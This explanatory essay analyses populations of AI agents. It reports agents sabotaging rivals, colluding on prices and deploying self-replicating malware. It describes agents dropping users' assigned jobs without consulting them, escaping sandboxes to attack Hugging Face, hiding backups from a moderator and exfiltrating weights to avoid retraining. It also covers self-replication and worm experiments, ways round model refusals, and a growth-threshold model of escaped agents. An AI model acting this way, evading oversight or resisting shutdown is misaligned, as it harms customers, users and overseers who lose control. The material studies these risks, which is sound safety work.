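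With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. In many runs one agent won by locking the others out, and in some all but one gave up. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, whereas 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

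The truces are encouraging, but the newer model did not behave well throughout. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders. Many then apologized, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead ended the fighting with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The losers dropped the jobs their users had given them, and nobody consulted those users first.

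Anthropic designed this experiment to make agents clash, so it cannot show how often they clash in ordinary use, although the company says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired it. A person who noticed the clash could have fixed it by changing two of the three instructions. But each instruction was harmless by itself, so anyone who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

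Agents that cooperate with each other can also harm outsiders. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, each aiming to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This harmed customers, just as the lack of fighting among Argentine ant nests harms native ants. Agents could also cooperate against the people who oversee them, since Potter and colleagues (2026) report that models may act to protect other models from shutdown.

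### Cooperation on a shared forum

The same team also found that agents can work together usefully. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. Agents running on Mythos Preview specialized in different kinds of flaw, built their own tools and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the group's finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so the forum's main advantage was that it let agents choose where to look.

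Groups were much worse at using what a single member knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and individual members held the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on other models 17 to 36 per cent. A minority could change a group in the naming game by repeating one letter, but here a member with a good reason to change course often failed to persuade the others or never spoke up.

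Reorganizing a group did not help much either. The researchers had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy computer game. Some groups were told to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The games were bad under all three arrangements. The choice of model made a clearer difference to how the agents worked together. Agents running on older models edited the same files and then abandoned much of the conflicting work, while agents on most of the newer models avoided conflict by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

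## Self-copying AI agents: experiments and a model of population growth

The laboratory groups had a fixed number of members, and OpenAI's agents grew in number only because the company kept starting new ones. A population of agents that could copy themselves would be harder to contain, because any that survived a shutdown could replace the ones that were lost.

An AI agent copies itself when it sets up a working duplicate on another computer without human help. The duplicate needs the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), software to run them, and instructions to follow. Copying the files without running them does not count. For the population to keep growing, the duplicate must also be able to copy itself.

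Most experiments so far have measured an agent's ability to copy itself, meaning how often it succeeds when someone tells it to. This differs from its tendency to copy itself, which is how often it tries without being told.

### Copying between weak servers

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate steps of copying. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The institute added that a model could pass every separate test and still fail at the whole task. Errors build up over a long series of steps. If each of eight steps works 90 per cent of the time, all eight work only 43 per cent of the time.

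Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then tested the whole task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a named server and leave a working copy of an AI model running there. The server hosted a website with one simple flaw and no defences. It also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which few real websites do, and it had the graphics processors (GPUs) that large AI models usually need.

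The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They instead copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
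| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months because the newer models were better at the steps after breaking in. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and got a working copy running in 29.

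Air and colleagues emphasize that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but the two models did different tasks. The Qwen agent copied its own, smaller weights and could hand that job to a second agent that started afresh, while the GPT agent had to copy about 119 gigabytes and do everything itself.

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all runs. This lower figure is a better guide to what would happen if an ordinary user gave such an instruction. Refusals would hinder a determined attacker less, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could get round their refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

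A chain of copies ends when a copy cannot make another, so the researchers also tested whether copies could replicate. They started Qwen3.5-122B from a copy that an earlier agent had made and set it to attack a new server. The success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each agent had only one attempt, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

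Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed such a chain across four machines. The researchers gave one instruction to an agent in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India. Each agent in the chain broke in through a different flaw and then started its successor. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued. This single demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed.

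The researchers had rented all four machines and told each agent where to find the next. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is less of an obstacle for small models, on networks that nobody is watching, and at companies that work with AI, where large transfers are routine.

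### A worm that plans its own attacks

An AI worm does not need a powerful processor on every machine it infects. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. When the worm took over a computer with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as internet-connected household devices, sent their prompts to that computer.

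The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines. They had given the machines security weaknesses that are common in real company networks. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

Conficker had a fixed set of ways to enter a computer, so owners could protect themselves by closing those. The AI worm worked out a separate attack for each machine and tried something else if the first failed. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. Closing one flaw would therefore stop one line of attack but not the others.

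The dependence on GPUs is a possible weakness. Defenders who found and disconnected the GPU machines running the model would also disable the weaker machines that relied on them, unless the weaker machines could reach another copy of the model. But each GPU machine runs independently, so defenders would have to find them all.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, told Fortune (2026) that he had no doubt AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability. But he cautioned that the researchers had shown it only against intentionally vulnerable targets in a controlled environment. A real network would probably have fewer vulnerabilities. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would be willing to add.

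### Anthropic's warning about household devices

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might take over the whole internet by building a lasting botnet. The company published experiments related to this forecast on 12 October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. No one could shut off such a population from a central point.

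In the experiments, models with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) or fewer could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with nine billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Only larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process, and they did so in simplified tests.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices had an access point that required no password, so Anthropic treats these results as an upper limit. Anthropic also linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together they could run a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens per second.

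At that speed, a 1,000-word answer takes about an hour and a million tokens take a month. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face produced millions of tokens in a few days. An agent on hijacked television boxes would have to use a much smaller model or work much more slowly than they did.

Slow agents could still become numerous. Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a population might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in 60 days, provided it did not run out of vulnerable devices and nobody removed any copies.

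Several experts thought Anthropic had overstated the danger. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems. Botnets such as Mozi have run on poorly secured household devices for years.

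Others took the warning more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction, saying the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

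Martin is right that the experiments do not show a present crisis, but Zhou and Freeman's main claim was about the coming months. It rests on a projection that small models, if they keep improving at their past rate, will match GLM-5.2's results by the end of 2026. Those results were on devices without passwords. Success against ordinary devices would require more than matching them, and the projection does not cover how long that would take.

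### Do agents try to copy themselves?

In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread or built them to do so. There is much less evidence about whether agents tend to spread without this. Air and colleagues cite several tests in which models tried to copy themselves or their weights under particular conditions. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to do so when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a cluster of computers. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to send its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

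Such tests show that certain situations can prompt the behaviour, but not how common those situations are in ordinary work. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent over two years.

Agents can also write a program that copies itself without copying the model that wrote it. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that in the Anthropic experiment where three Claude agents received conflicting programming jobs, some of them used self-replicating malware against the others. Such a program may be as hard to remove as any other worm, but it does not add an AI agent to the population, and it cannot invent new methods without access to a model.

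Agents' low tendency to copy themselves also offers limited protection if people want them to spread. Criminals already release worms, and they can remove an open-weight model's safety training. This tendency matters most when nobody intends the agents to spread, as with the message boards at OpenAI.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking in, breaking out and full escape. This distinction helps sort the incidents of 2026, which news reports often describe in the same words.

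OpenAI's agents reached the internet from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Their escape from the sandboxes was limited, because they ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so the company could shut them down. In a full escape, an agent would keep running on computers that its developer did not control and could not switch off.

Nobody had publicly documented a full escape by early December 2026. Palisade's agents and the research worm ran independently after copying themselves, but only on machines the researchers owned or rented and could turn off. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted by Saxton.

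A small escape might go unnoticed for some time, given that OpenAI took more than two months to recognize what its agents were doing on its own servers. But a single escaped agent, like most introduced plants, might survive for a while and then disappear without starting a lasting population.

### Why cooperating agents may have a threshold

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) mathematically model when an escaped population would grow. They count in units, each an active AI system that can help add others. An agent and the assistants it directs count as one unit if they act as one system, so 15 television boxes that jointly run one model would also count as one.

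New units need not be copies of old ones. Agents could use stolen accounts to run more agents, install an open-weight model on a hacked computer, or recruit agents that already exist, as happened on OpenAI's message board. The population changes at the rate

dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ] / τ

Here N is the number of units and dN/dt is its rate of change. An attempt to add units takes an average time τ, and N cooperating units succeed with probability p(N). A successful attempt adds an average of κ new units for each existing one. Meanwhile, the population loses a fraction μ of its units because defenders shut them down, stolen passwords expire or computing budgets run out.

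If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, N agents add κqN units on average during one attempt and lose μN. With κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and q = 0.1, ten agents add one unit and lose two, while 1,000 agents add 100 and lose 200. Gains and losses rise in the same proportion, so the population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, whatever its size. Independent agents therefore have no critical number.

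Cooperating agents can share discoveries and divide up the work, so their chance of success, p(N), may rise with the size of the group, N. The population still grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ, but a group that is too small to meet this condition may meet it by adding members, even if no agent becomes more capable. The size at which p(N) equals μ/κ is a threshold below which the population declines and above which it grows. Biologists would call this a strong Allee effect.

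To calculate the threshold, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for p(N). They treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree contains several times as many paths as the last, so reaching it takes several times as much work. They assume that a larger group does proportionally more work, and that each further level resolves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail. Together these assumptions give

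p(N) = 1 − (1 − r)(N/M)^(−β)

where M is the size of a group that someone has tested and r is its success rate. The constant β, which they call the collaboration gain, measures how much a larger group helps. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, from 90 per cent to 87.8 per cent. These reductions compound over many doublings, so a group of 10,000 would succeed about 28 per cent of the time.

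Suppose that the population needs a success rate of 20 per cent to grow. Setting p(N) equal to that rate and solving for N gives the threshold:

16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that it was safe, but in this model a population of 500 of the same agents would grow on average.

Small changes to the inputs have very large effects:

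| Example | Success rate of 16 agents | Success rate needed | β | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 0.035 | 463 |
| Faster removal | 10% | 30% | 0.035 | about 21,000 |
| More capable agents | 15% | 20% | 0.035 | about 90 |
| Smaller gain from cooperation | 10% | 20% | 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| Larger gain from cooperation | 10% | 20% | 0.069 | about 90 |

If κ is 1, the second row means that defenders remove 30 per cent of the agents during each attempt instead of 20, which raises the threshold about 45-fold. But a modest improvement in the agents cuts the threshold by four fifths, so a threshold measured for one model cannot be relied on for its successor.

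### How much depends on the assumptions?

Nobody has measured β for the task of adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka compared their formula with OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on two other kinds of task. On a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, the best-fitting values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range alone, the threshold in the example varies from about 1,800 agents to about 90. Each value is based on only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that many other curves would fit the results equally well.

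There is some evidence from larger groups. In cited research, agents became better at reproducing software as their number rose to 1,024, and each doubling improved performance by a roughly equal amount. Cooperation may help little or not at all on other tasks. For example, Anthropic's groups failed to use information that one member had.

Crawley and Tanaka consider a case in which the benefits of cooperation level off, perhaps because every result has to pass through one coordinator. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 463 to about 550. If β is below about 0.026, however, there is no threshold, and a population of any size declines. In another case, overcrowding makes very large groups less productive, and the population grows only while it has between about 760 and 2,600 members.

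The model also assumes that resources never run short and that a successful attempt benefits every member, so 1,000 agents gain ten times as many new agents from a success as 100 do. This makes sense if they discover a flaw in a very common device, which each of them can then exploit. It makes less sense if they break into one data centre with room for 100 more agents. Suppose each success adds at most 100 agents and 20 per cent of the population disappears during each attempt. At 500 agents, the losses equal the largest possible gain, so the population could not keep growing beyond that size.

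The constant loss rate is also doubtful, because a large population is easier to notice, and defenders who discover it may remove much of it at once. Heavy use of Artifactory, for example, led OpenAI to take it offline. If the loss rate rises with population size, growth may stop well before resources run out. The loss rate can also fall as the population grows if defenders have little capacity, as on the German wiki, which had one moderator.

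Defenders might try to raise the loss rate with their own AI agents. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) expects the internet to become a complex ecology of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release defending agents into it. The worm Welchia disrupted networks while removing another worm, Blaster, which is a reason to test such agents carefully before releasing them.

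A less obvious problem is that the equation describes averages, while a joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole group. Again with κ equal to 1 and a 20 per cent loss during each attempt, a population just above 463 agents succeeds about once in five attempts. A success multiplies its size by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8, so one success and four failures shrink it to about 74 per cent of its original size. The average still grows because a few lucky populations become enormous. With these numbers, a typical population would grow only if it started with about 7,800 agents. A smaller one would usually die out, but not always, so a population below that number is not necessarily safe.

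These objections make any particular threshold hard to believe, including 463. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and say it does not establish whether existing populations are near a threshold. Their more limited conclusion is sound. If cooperation makes agents better at acquiring resources, a test of a small group cannot rule out growth in a large one.

### Testing larger groups gradually

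Crawley and Tanaka propose two changes to how AI companies test their models. In what they call ecological red teaming, researchers would place groups of agents in a controlled environment and measure how the agents' success at hacking or copying themselves changes with group size. The researchers would also estimate how many agents the captured computers could support and how quickly defenders would remove the agents.

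Under the other proposal, population pacing, companies would increase the number of deployed agents in steps and keep it below the estimated threshold. They would have to repeat the measurements for every new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka intend the proposal to complement Amodei's call to slow the growth of the models' capabilities.

AI agents are already used in much larger groups than they are tested in. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. Tests with 100 or 1,000 agents would be expensive but far more informative than extrapolating from three data points, because they would show whether the success rate keeps rising, levels off or falls.

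Larger tests carry some risk, because an experiment meant to find the threshold may cross it. A company would need a reliable way to stop every agent and an environment with no route to outside computers. OpenAI's sandboxes turned out to have such a route.

A company may also not know how large its cooperating groups are. OpenAI's message boards formed among agents that were mostly supposed to work alone, so a limit on the size of official teams would not have prevented them. Population pacing would have to count all the agents that could reach one another, including those nobody had asked to cooperate. Even then, it would cover only agents that a company runs itself. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and a person who wants a worm to spread has no reason to keep its numbers low.

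## Are robust agent populations harder to steer or contain?

People have controlled some of the populations described so far much more successfully than others. The table compares what sustains each one, how it affects others, what intervention achieved and where it is vulnerable.

| Case | What keeps it going | Effect on others | What intervention achieved | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine ants | Many queens; nests that don't fight | Displace native ants | Cleared some small areas; reduced larger infestations | Workers share slow poison |
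| Fire ants | Queens that fly to new land | Sting people and livestock | Cleared Australian ports, but not south-east Queensland | Do best on disturbed land |
| Yellow crazy ants on Christmas Island | Honeydew from scale insects | Killed millions of red crabs | Bait worked for a few years at a time; a wasp now attacks the scale insects | Honeydew supply |
| Cane toads | Up to 30,000 eggs at a time; broad diet | Poison native predators | Traps clear tadpoles from single ponds | Tadpoles follow traces of toad poison |
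| Mealybug wasp | Breeds where its prey is | Protects cassava | None needed | Depends on its prey |
| *Wolbachia* in mosquitoes | Uninfected females lose eggs | Reduces dengue | Release lasted in Niterói; a larvicide largely undid it in Rio | Declines below a threshold |
| Conficker | Unpatched computers | Spread fake antivirus software; disrupted networks | Cut off the operators; infections then fell about 37 per cent a year | A patch and a strong password |
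| OpenAI's agents | Stored messages; a supply of new agents | Broke into Hugging Face | Wiping messages failed; shutting down the agents worked | Ran on their developer's computers |
| Laboratory agent groups | Conformity and shared bias | Mostly none; some colluded on prices | Minorities of very different sizes changed habits | Well-connected agents |
| Self-copying agents in tests | Copies on many machines | Took over test machines | Researchers could switch off the machines | Need for GPUs |

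Every population in the table can persist, but their effects range from the loss of native ants to a large fall in dengue. That fits Ricciardi and Cohen's finding that a species' rate of spread does not predict how much harm it does.

Successful control also depends on factors other than how robust or capable the population is. Conficker was a fixed program that outlasted every campaign against it, while OpenAI stopped a group of far more capable agents about ten days after the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI owned the computers involved, whereas Conficker's opponents didn't own the infected machines. The size of the infestation also matters. Argentine ants cover much of California but were eradicated from the island of Tiritiri Matangi, mainly because the infestation there was small.

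These cases probably make control look harder than it usually is. Most introduced plants fail to establish themselves, and computer worms that stop after infecting a few dozen machines are rarely documented. The table can help explain why some populations resist control, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

### The argument and its weak step

The claim that robust populations are harder to control rests on a short argument:

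1. A robust population keeps going when something disturbs it.
2. Steering, containing or removing a population disturbs it.
3. So a robust population keeps going when people try to steer, contain or remove it.

A population is robust only against particular disturbances, so its robustness does not imply that it is harder to steer or contain. A population that survives droughts, predators or crashed computers may not survive poison, software patches or a shutdown order. The conclusion requires the further premise that whatever protects the population from ordinary trouble also protects it from people trying to control it.

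Robustness sometimes makes a population harder to steer or contain. An ant population with thousands of nests can recover from losing many of them in the same way, whether the cause is a flood or an exterminator. But a feature that makes a population robust can also help people intervene. Argentine ants share food throughout the colony, which presumably helps them through shortages but also carries slow poison to the queens. OpenAI's agents kept their discoveries in a shared store, so the group could lose an agent without losing what it had learned. The store also gave OpenAI a single place to cut off and investigators a record of what had happened.

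The argument is weaker still for steering, because a population can survive while its behaviour changes. In Rio, mosquitoes without the bacterium Wolbachia recovered from a new larvicide within weeks, so they are hard to remove. In Niterói, health workers left the mosquitoes in place and used Wolbachia to make them less able to transmit dengue. This relied on the mosquitoes breeding successfully, since that is how the bacterium spreads. Whether a population will resist steering depends on how robust the particular behaviour is, which may have little to do with how robust the population is.

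### Robust, yet fragile

In *Complexity and Robustness* (2002), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that such sturdy systems have weak points because engineering and natural selection both tune a system to the disturbances it usually meets. Protecting one part of a system leaves fewer resources for protecting the others. The result is a "robust, yet fragile" system that copes very well with expected shocks but can suffer enormous damage from a rare shock or a small design flaw.

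One of their illustrations is a forest whose manager places firebreaks where sparks usually land. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that a strip of forest is 100 kilometres long and that a fire burns the whole stretch between two firebreaks. Ninety per cent of sparks land in the first ten kilometres, and the manager can afford two breaks. If the manager puts them at five and ten kilometres, the average fire burns

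0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5 kilometres

Evenly spaced breaks would let the average fire burn about 33 kilometres, so the tuned forest is much better protected. But if the pattern changes and sparks fall evenly along the strip, the average fire in the tuned forest burns

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 81.5 kilometres

The evenly divided forest still loses about 33.

The agents on the German wiki gave their backups names that a moderator working alphabetically would reach last. This protected their notes from the moderator, but a company could still switch the agents off. Conficker's developers used encryption to stop anyone else from commanding the infected machines, but an owner who installed a newer version of Windows removed the flaw that the worm had first used.

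Carlson and Doyle's argument gives a reason to look for weak points, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one in time or be able to use it. Using one can also do unintended harm. The bait that kills yellow crazy ants can also kill robber crabs, and disconnecting every computer that might host an escaped agent would stop much legitimate work.

A weak point may also disappear after people exploit it. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that in AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape control (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

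Suppose one group of agents in 1,000 has a habit, such as hiding copies of its notes, that lets it escape a security check 90 per cent of the time. Other groups escape 10 per cent of the time. After three checks, fewer than two groups in every 1,000 remain, but about 42 per cent of those have the habit. The checks have been very effective, and they become counterproductive only if the survivors can multiply or pass the habit on, so a company that checks its agents needs to know whether survivors can do either.

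Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on groups of AI agents, applies the same reasoning to OpenAI in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anderson argues that anything that removes some rogue groups, whether deliberate monitoring or an accidental wipe, will favour the most covert and persistent ones. That is plausible in the long run, but it probably doesn't explain the second message board. OpenAI's wipe erased every group's messages at once, and the habit of writing them survived because training had reinforced it.

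### When the robust behaviour is good

A population may also be robust in doing what people want. The laboratory groups that ran on Google's Gemma went back to their original opinion on renewable energy as soon as the stubborn agents had left, so an intruder who wanted a lasting change would have failed. If developers could make honesty or respect for other people's computers equally stable, a few corrupted agents would do much less damage.

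Operators sometimes need to change how a group of agents behaves, and the habits that help the group resist intruders may also make it harder to correct. Anderson worries that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents will tie them more closely to their current goals and make them less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct or stop them.

Anthropic found that such training can have unwanted effects, though not quite the one Anderson fears. After it trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and run businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated businesses. Anderson reports that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left the training out for Claude Opus 4.8. This is one of the better examples of steering, because the company changed the agents' behaviour by removing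 the training behind it. The change worked on models that Anthropic controls, but it would not have reached copies already running elsewhere.

A heating system resolves the conflict between robustness and control with a temperature dial, which an office can lock. Similarly, agents could resist pressure in general but accept instructions from someone with authority over them. OpenAI's agents did not do this reliably. One treated another agent's message as permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Within days of the board's opening, some agents were signing their messages with cryptographic keys, so proving who sent a message is easy. But the agents also have to know whose permission counts and care about it.

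### Could rival AIs keep one another in check?

Some writers hope that many AIs will restrain one another, so that people will not have to control agent populations from outside. "Keep them skeptically competitive with each other, and ethics might emerge organically," the science-fiction writer David Brin writes in a post republished as Amazing Stories' *Ah, the Unabomber*. He says this happened among people in societies shaped by the Enlightenment. People may be unable to hold an AI to account if it is far more capable than they are, but a rival AI might be able to. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* calls this "reciprocal accountability" and imagines great minds that compete vigorously but politely, under civil rules.

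*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds the historical argument that concentrated power has tended to go with totalitarianism and even genocide, while institutions that divide power have proved more resilient and better for people. It also warns that if one project seemed about to take control of the world, rival powers might attack first. This is the best version of the optimistic view because it compares a world of many AIs with a world ruled by one, rather than with an ideal world. Brin and others who share this view can accept that many AIs would be dangerous and still prefer them to a single ruling AI.

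But the historical evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Long-lasting ecosystems, markets and societies have settled into some kind of equilibrium, and those that did not are mostly gone. Lake Victoria had hundreds of cichlid fish species, and many of them disappeared after people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds. A visitor unaware of this history could look at either place today and see species living in balance.

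Because of survivorship bias, we can't infer from old systems how often new ones reach a balance, but this doesn't mean that new ones usually fail to. A separate problem, as Guam illustrates, is that a system may settle down only after it has lost some of its members, and people could be among those lost.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes a more pessimistic argument from ecology. Under the principle of competitive exclusion, two species cannot stably share one niche, so self-replicating AIs might drive people out if both need the same limited resources. However, species often coexist by using different resources, and AIs do not need food or air. They do need electricity, land and metals, so they could compete with people, but we cannot infer from the principle how severe that competition would be.

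A balance also requires rivals to be similar in strength and to remain rivals. *Could a company overpower nations* points out that the leading AI companies are now only months apart, but a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability if AI greatly speeds up AI research. It also describes a scenario in which the AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with those of the people they are supposed to serve. These AIs might cooperate against both governments, even if their own goals differed.

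*The polarity problem* uses a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single ruling AI would be good for people 10 per cent of the time. If there are ten AIs and their chances are independent, at least one shares humanity's values 65 per cent of the time, but a majority does so only about once in 7,000 cases. More AIs therefore help if one friendly AI is enough to protect people, and hurt if friendly AIs need a majority. The chances would not be independent if the AIs were copies of one model. Ten copies would probably all share humanity's values or all lack them, so they would offer little more protection than one.

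Argentine ants provide some support for the optimists. Rival supercolonies keep one another small in South America, while one with few rivals has displaced native ants across much of California. Competition between groups seems to protect other species in South America, though climate and other competitors also differ between the two places. This protection requires several groups that treat one another as strangers, and thousands of agents that run on one model and share a message board are more like the Californian supercolony.

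Anthropic's experiments give little reason to think that rivalry or peace among agents is enough to protect outsiders. Claude agents given conflicting orders opposed one another even though they ran on the same model, and some used self-replicating malware to do it. Agents competing to sell goods quickly agreed on prices at their customers' expense. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) suggests that AIs might form coalitions against any one of them that became too powerful, but that competition between them could gradually erode the values people had given them.

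Brin's examples come from human societies, where rivals compete under courts and laws and need one another's goods and labour. Competition alone does not create these conditions, so someone would have to build the equivalent for AI agents.

### Safe agents can form unsafe groups

Anderson argues that making every agent safe often fails to make the group safe, because a group can lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous one that none of them has. Anderson's clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used one part of a system of Claude agents to split the operation into harmless-looking tasks, which other agents carried out. Each agent could refuse obviously harmful requests and still contribute to the attack.

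Work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, which Anderson cites, shows that agents may also be corrigible individually but not as a group. As an invented example, suppose that three agents each stop whenever a person tells them to, and that each also has the sensible-looking instruction to restart any other agent that has stopped. An operator who stops them one at a time will never finish, even though every agent obeys every order. The operator has to stop all three at once or change the restart instruction.

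Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, are more concerned with competition between good agents and bad ones. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten keep fishing and return with full holds, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Among people, reputation and law reduce the disadvantage of restraint, but agents have few such institutions. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents would generally make the whole system safer, but they conclude that developers should put as much effort into the rules and incentives between agents as into the agents themselves.

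The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for these group effects than it seems. Agents did cite what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving more than it corrupted good ones. It did make the group more capable, because agents used methods that others had found. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of bad ideas spreading easily from agent to agent is easy to reduce for now.

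### How good is the comparison with invasive species?

After the Hugging Face attack, Perrigo's *TIME* article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026) suggested using invasive species to understand the risk of an AI escape. In *Ant Colonies in the Machine* (2026), the programmer Ben Houston instead compares small agents to foraging ants. Most fail, but the few that succeed leave trails for others to follow. Houston expects such "distributed AI pests" to become as common in computer networks as ants are outdoors.

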